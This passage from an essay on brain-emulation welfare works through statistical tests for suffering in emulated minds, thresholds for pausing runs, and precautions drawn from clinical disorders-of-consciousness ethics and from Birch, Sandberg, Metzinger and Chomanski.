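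A report of distress could be wrong too. The fault might have created false memories, or the repaired emulation might be guessing how it felt. People who have had delirium remember events that never happened, and 34 of the 77 patients in the interviews thought their delirium had been shorter than their records showed. Patients who feared murderers that did not exist were presumably still afraid, so a false belief about events does not discredit a report of feeling. The team should ask the emulation open questions before mentioning distress, and should not tell it what the recordings showed until it has answered.

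The team has to change one thing at a time to separate distress caused by the malfunction from distress caused by the situation. Before repairing the fault, it could explain to the emulation where it is and what has happened. Twelve of the delirium patients said that reminders of the date or place had helped. If the distress marker falls after the explanation, the situation was at least part of the cause. If it falls only after the repair, the fault was probably responsible, although the repair might also have allowed the emulation to understand the explanation.

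An emulated mouse cannot answer questions, but the team could pair the faulty run with a particular simulated place or smell and see whether the repaired mouse avoids that place or smell. Avoidance would show that the mouse had learned something negative about the run. This would be weaker evidence of suffering than a report, but stronger than a marker that nobody has linked to behaviour.

Repairing an emulation can also cause suffering. It might create a conscious subject where there was none, or let a confused one understand clearly that it is trapped. Questions can also bring back bad memories. Tietgen and colleagues spoke to 29 of their patients again after three months, and 10 were still distressed by the delirium or afraid of another episode.

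### False alarms over a hundred runs

A team that is still adjusting an emulation could easily make 100 test runs. Suppose that none of them involves distress, that each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that the errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

The team should expect about five. A report that "one of our runs showed signs of suffering" would then mean almost nothing. To keep the probability of any false alarm across all 100 runs at 5%, the rate for each run would have to be

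1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.05%

or about 1 in 2,000. Few tests could meet that threshold without missing most real cases. Even showing that a test meets it would be hard, because the team would need about 6,000 control runs without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.05%. Someone might be suffering in the control runs too.

A two-stage test is more practical. The team could use the 5% threshold to decide which runs to examine more closely, then apply a different test with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the two tests' errors are independent, both will give a false positive in 0.05% of runs. Repeating the original test on the same saved state with the same inputs would not help, because it would give the same answer.

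The 99.4% figure also holds only if errors are independent between runs. Runs of one emulation share most of their settings, so a single wrong setting could cause a false alarm in all 100. The chance of at least one false alarm would then be closer to 5%, but a false alarm would produce 100 positive results. The team might mistake these for overwhelming evidence, although they would be little stronger as evidence than a single positive result.

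### Combining two markers

Markers can be redundant in the same way. Suppose the team thinks suffering is 10% likely, then observes two markers that each appear in 80% of runs with suffering and 20% of runs without it. Each marker is four times as likely to appear if the emulation is suffering.

Suppose 1,000 such runs include 100 with suffering and 900 without. If the markers are independent within each group, both will appear in 64 of the runs with suffering (80% of 80%) and 36 of the runs without (20% of 20%), so a run with both markers has a 64% probability of suffering. If the second marker always appears with the first, it adds no information. Both will then appear in 80 runs with suffering and 180 without, and the probability is 31% (80 in 260).

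Neurons that fire too easily could produce both a simulated grimace and an EEG pain signature, so the two may not be independent evidence. The team can check for this by raising and lowering the suspected setting and seeing whether the markers change together. It should prefer markers that fail for different reasons, such as a pain signature and a later report from the repaired emulation.

Even markers that fail for different technical reasons are partly redundant if the team doubts that computers can feel. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the computer feels nothing. If it puts the probability of suffering at 10%, it must put the probability that the emulated brain is in a state that would be suffering in a person at 20%. Of 1,000 runs, 100 involve suffering, another 100 reproduce the same state without anything being felt, and 800 do neither. With the same rates of 80%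 and 20%, both markers appear in 64, 64 and 32 of these runs respectively, so the probability of suffering when both appear is 64 in 160, or 40%. The earlier figure of 64% is right only if the team is certain that an emulation can feel.

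## Precautions when the tests cannot decide

After testing an emulation, a team will usually still be unsure whether it is suffering. The team has to decide how much risk to accept, which depends on how bad it would be to miss real suffering or to infer suffering where there is none.

### When to pause a run

Let *C* be the cost of pausing a run that involves no suffering, mostly lost time. Let *H* be the net harm of continuing a run that does involve suffering, meaning the harm of the suffering minus whatever the team gains by not pausing. If *p* is the probability of suffering, the expected cost of pausing is (1 − *p*) *C* and the expected cost of continuing is *p* *H*. Pausing is the better choice when *p* *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) *C*, which is the same as

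*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *H* is fifty times *C*, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

Suppose the team thinks suffering is 10% likely and uses a test with a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 38%, which is the share of visibly responsive patients that fMRI and EEG detected. Of 1,000 such runs, 100 involve suffering, and the test misses 62 of them. It is negative in 855 of the other 900. The probability of suffering after a negative result is therefore 62 in 917, or about 7%, which is more than three times the threshold. After a positive result it is 46%. The team should pause in either case, so the test can only help it decide what to do next. The test would matter more if the team had started at 1%, because a positive result would then raise the probability from below the threshold to 7%.

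To bring a 10% probability of suffering below the threshold with one negative result, a test would need a sensitivity of at least 83%. PCI's sensitivity was about 95% in minimally conscious patients, and at that level a negative result would lower the probability to 0.6%. But if there were a one in five chance that PCI does not work on emulations and comes out positive 5% of the time whether or not they suffer, a negative result would lower the probability only to 2.6%. Even an endless series of negative results would lower it only to 2.2%, because a test that doesn't work would produce the same series.

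All these figures are illustrative, and the ratio of *H* to *C* is a moral judgement that cannot be measured from recordings. The threshold is 17% if *H* is five times *C*, in which case the team can carry on without testing, and 0.1% if *H* is a thousand times *C*. *H* grows with the length of the run and the number of copies. *C* can include more than money. Emulated animals might one day replace real ones in laboratories, so a needless delay could mean more experiments on real animals.

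### Pain relief without proof of pain

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) describes Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 with an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Staff presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube, and she wondered why she did not eat. When she had recovered enough to use a keyboard, she described how frightening it had been when staff suctioned her through the mouth. She had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

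Birch proposes that when a patient with any disorder of consciousness shows a sign that would indicate pain or distress in a conscious patient, staff should interpret it the same way and give pain relief. Hawkins thinks doctors should strongly consider pain relief for all these patients, even those with a negative scan, because scans miss so many aware people. She also adopts Matthew Braddock's idea of "precautionary personhood", which means that doctors who are in doubt should assume a patient is conscious, because denying a conscious person's personhood is the worse mistake.

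Strong painkillers can make patients drowsy. Hawkins advises doctors to weigh pain relief against alertness and rehabilitation, and to review the decision over time. Drowsiness could also make an aware patient fail a command-following test, so giving painkillers as a precaution can increase the risk of overlooking awareness.

Current guidelines broadly support treating pain without first proving awareness. The American guideline advises staff to always assess and treat pain. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians' *The clinical management of people with PDOC* (2020) covers prolonged disorders of consciousness, which last more than four weeks. The College recommends that staff act as if the patient were aware whenever they give care, explain what they are doing, watch for signs of pain and manage it. It also recommends that they review the patient's drugs every four to eight weeks, particularly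 those that may reduce awareness, such as opiates. Unlike Hawkins, the College does not recommend painkillers for patients who show no sign of pain. It acknowledges that its advice rests mainly on consensus and that there is no good evidence of how common or severe pain is in these patients.

The more effort or risk a precaution involves, the more likely awareness or pain must be to justify it. Explaining a procedure to a patient takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if awareness is very unlikely. An opioid can have serious side effects, so giving one requires a higher probability of pain.

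Experts can also go wrong by treating the majority view as certain. In 2010, a working group of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded that a fetus cannot feel pain before 24 weeks, partly because most pain neuroscientists thought pain requires the cortex. Birch objects that a majority view does not rule out the alternatives. Stuart Derbyshire, a member of the group, changed his mind and argued in 2020 that pain might be possible from about 12 weeks. His reasons included the scans of people who could not feel pain and the case of the patient who felt it despite extensive brain damage. A team would repeat the working group's mistake if it ruled out suffering in an emulation because most of its members doubted computers can feel.

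### Treating an emulation like the original

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for treating emulated animals. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he thinks it best to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and to treat it accordingly. Pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse would then be as wrong as pinching a real mouse's tail. He told Live Science that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so it is better to be safe than sorry. He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

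The principle protects an emulated animal only as well as people protect the real one. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) states that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species researchers use most. The principle also gives less guidance for a test run than for a finished emulation, because a mouse model with a wrong parameter may be in a state no mouse has ever been in.

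Blocking pain could also spoil the experiment. A real mouse guards an injured paw and learns to avoid what hurt it. If the team removes the pain signals, it can't check whether the emulation does the same, and it may not be able to tell whether a new fault comes from the original model or from the removal. An emulation without a pain system would also be useless for testing painkillers. The team can partly solve these problems by comparing the emulation with real mice that have received a painkiller, and by restoring the signals only for short runs that need them. A stronger objection is that blocking pain might not prevent much suffering. Ars Technica points out that it would not be enough, because animals also suffer in other ways.

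### A rule against creating suffering

Emulations would not need painkillers if nobody created one that could suffer. In *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes that people should not deliberately create conscious suffering in artificial agents, or even risk it, "unless we have good reasons to do so". He imagines an ethics committee receiving an application to breed infants with cognitive and emotional deficits for research. Everyone would expect the committee to refuse. He predicts that the first conscious machines would be much like those infants, because engineering errors would leave them half-blind, half-deaf and unable to regulate themselves. They would probably have many negative emotions, which their makers might not recognise.

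This prediction fits test runs well. But a deficit does not always make a life miserable, as the survey of locked-in people showed. The committee also knows that infants can suffer, whereas a team running an emulation must allow that it may not be conscious.

The exception for "good reasons" is hard to apply. Metzinger expects the committee to refuse his fictional applicants even though they say their work could help cure psychiatric diseases, so he seems to require more than a medical benefit. A strict reading would prohibit nearly every test run, because anyone who is unsure whether software can feel has to accept some risk, while a loose reading would let any team with a worthy project go ahead. Chomanski, who counts Metzinger among the supporters of an outright ban, objects that a ban would give up the possible benefits of emulations and could drive the work onto a black market.

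### Proportionate precautions

Birch looks for something between a ban and no restriction. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short but might qualify after more research is an "investigation priority".

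Birch's first condition solves a problem with the pausing formula. Anyone who imagines a large enough *H* could use the formula to justify pausing a spreadsheet, however unlikely it is to feel anything. The condition excludes the spreadsheet because no evidence makes its suffering a realistic possibility. An accurate emulation of a fly would be harder to exclude, since Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates. He told IEEE Spectrum in *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that emulating an animal's nervous system is the most obvious route to sentient AI, and that people might create such an AI long before they realise it.

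The second condition could exclude a badly malfunctioning emulation if nobody understands it well enough to say what would help. However, the team can pause a run without knowing what is wrong, so the team always has at least one precaution.

For sentience candidates, Birch proposes that a citizens' panel or similar body debate whether each precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. If the precaution were simulated painkillers, the panel might ask whether they would reduce the risk enough, whether a less disruptive measure would work as well, and whether laboratories already give real mice the same protection. Birch also wants companies to need a licence for work that carries even a small risk of creating a sentience candidate. To get a licence, they would have to sign up to a code of good practice that includes transparency. He also wants regulation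 to stay ahead of the risks that current technology poses.

No panel could meet while a run is in progress, so it would have to settle the rules beforehand. It could, for example, decide how many needless pauses are worth accepting to prevent one hour of suffering, which would give the team its ratio of *H* to *C*. Two panels could also reach opposite conclusions about the same precaution. That objection is harder to answer, but without a panel the team would set the ratio itself, and it has an interest in continuing.

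### Who protects an emulation

Chomanski is concerned with this conflict of interest. He adopts a definition under which someone is extremely vulnerable if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from one other party, who is free to withhold it. An emulation depends in this way on whoever controls its computer, who can alter, copy or erase it. Young children are similarly dependent, but an emulated adult might remain so for its whole existence.

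To find out when it is acceptable to create such a being, he imagines a genie who offers to let an embryo grow up if one man will always control a device in the child's brain. The device can change the child's moods and personality, or kill the child. It is acceptable for the man to agree if everyone in his world reliably acts justly, but not if people there enjoy cruelty. Real people are somewhere in between, so the answer depends on whether institutions make it in people's interest to behave well.

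He doubts that licensing boards and ethics committees would be enough, because self-interested people with limited knowledge would run them too. He makes the same objection to Sandberg's suggestion that emulated people should legally own the hardware they run on. He would rather have emulated people earn an income and pay competing agencies to protect them, so they could leave an agency that failed them.

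This cannot work for an emulation that produces no intelligible output, since it can't earn money or sign a contract. Chomanski recognises the problem with animal emulations and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He concedes that potential plaintiffs would then profit from abuse. They would also have to convince a court that the emulation had suffered, which the tests can't establish.

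A remark in one of his footnotes may be more useful. If an emulation is the same person as the original, people could arrange protection before being scanned. They could also leave instructions about when to pause or delete a faulty copy, much as patients in Britain can refuse treatment in advance. But people are poor at predicting how they would feel, so someone might order the deletion of a copy that would have wanted to continue.

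### Treating inert software as a patient

With a threshold of 2%, up to 98 of every 100 pauses could be needless. That is acceptable if pausing uses few resources, but full care for a patient uses many. Sandberg raises this problem in a passage that BioEdge quotes. He writes that if it is wrong to let a human patient die, it is wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories could end up with many emulated "patients" that use a lot of resources, do nothing to improve the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure. If these emulations felt nothing, the money could have gone to patients or animals that do feel.

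Most of this cost comes from keeping the emulations running. A hundred saved runs of a mouse-sized emulation, at up to two terabytes each, would need at most 200 terabytes of storage, which a laboratory that can emulate a mouse could easily afford.

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* warns of a different risk, that people who are too quick to attribute minds to machines overestimate the machines and underestimate themselves. The paper ties consciousness to life but concedes that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing, so its warning probably applies more to chatbots than to accurate emulations.

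### Choices during a run

A team that suspects suffering can do several things, and each relies on an assumption.

| Choice | What it assumes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | Nothing is felt while nothing in the model changes | The same suffering resumes on restart |
| Save the state | The saved copy is complete | Someone may run it again without safeguards |
| Slow the run | Experience keeps pace with simulated time | Suffering continues |
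| Sedate the emulation | A simulated drug works as a real one does in a brain | Sedation hides distress instead of ending it |
| Repair the fault | The team has found the cause | The repair creates or worsens suffering |
| Delete every copy | Nobody is there, or the emulation has no future worth having | The team cannot undo it |

Pausing an emulation relies on the safest assumption, because experience presumably requires something to happen. Doctors don't have this option. If a doctor waits a week for more information, a patient in pain suffers for another week, but a paused emulation experiences nothing in the meantime. Since this makes *C* small, the threshold for pausing an emulation should usually be lower than for giving a patient a strong drug.

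Running the emulation more slowly gives the team time to think but does not make any simulated minute less painful. At a hundredth of normal speed, the emulation would experience six minutes during a ten-hour discussion. It would experience nothing during a pause, so slowing makes sense only if the team needs to watch the activity as it unfolds. Slowing could also isolate an emulated person from everyone outside. *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Gizmodo's report of a talk by Sandberg, includes among its open questions whether human emulations have a right to run in real time.

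Sedation is useful if the run has to continue, for example while the team tests a repair. The team could strengthen inhibition throughout the model, as many anaesthetics do in the brain. But some patients under anaesthesia have squeezed a hand to signal pain, and a simulated drug might stop the emulation from responding without stopping its distress. The team should not take a quiet emulation as evidence that sedation has worked.

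Repair is the only choice that could give a suffering emulation a better life. The team can work on the saved state while nothing is running, but it needs another test run to check each repair. Two hundred test runs of ten seconds each would add up to about 33 minutes of possible suffering. The team can reduce this by blocking pain signals during the runs and stopping each run as soon as it has the data it needs. Repairing a human emulation might also change the person's memories or character, and the person may be unable to consent.

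Deletion prevents any further suffering but may also kill someone. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad partly because it irreversibly ends experience and identity, so deleting an emulation and restoring it from a backup may be only a partial death, in which it loses the memories formed since the backup. Restoring a backup helps only if the backup was in a good state, and it does not undo what the emulation has already felt. The principle of analogy would probably permit deleting a mouse emulation, since laboratories routinely kill mice after experiments. Sandberg is less sure about human emulations. He thinks researchers may have a duty to care for one that is brain-damaged, and he leaves open whether it would be acceptable to store it while they try to make a better version.

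Indefinite storage also has a drawback, because an emulation that nobody ever restarts is no better off than a deleted one. But the team has no reason to rush deletion. Birch argues that if doctors had a humane way to hasten death later, they would no longer have a strong reason to withdraw life support within days of an injury, before the patient's condition is stable. The case for waiting is stronger for a saved emulation because it does not deteriorate or suffer in storage, so the team can put off deletion until it has better tests or a repair.
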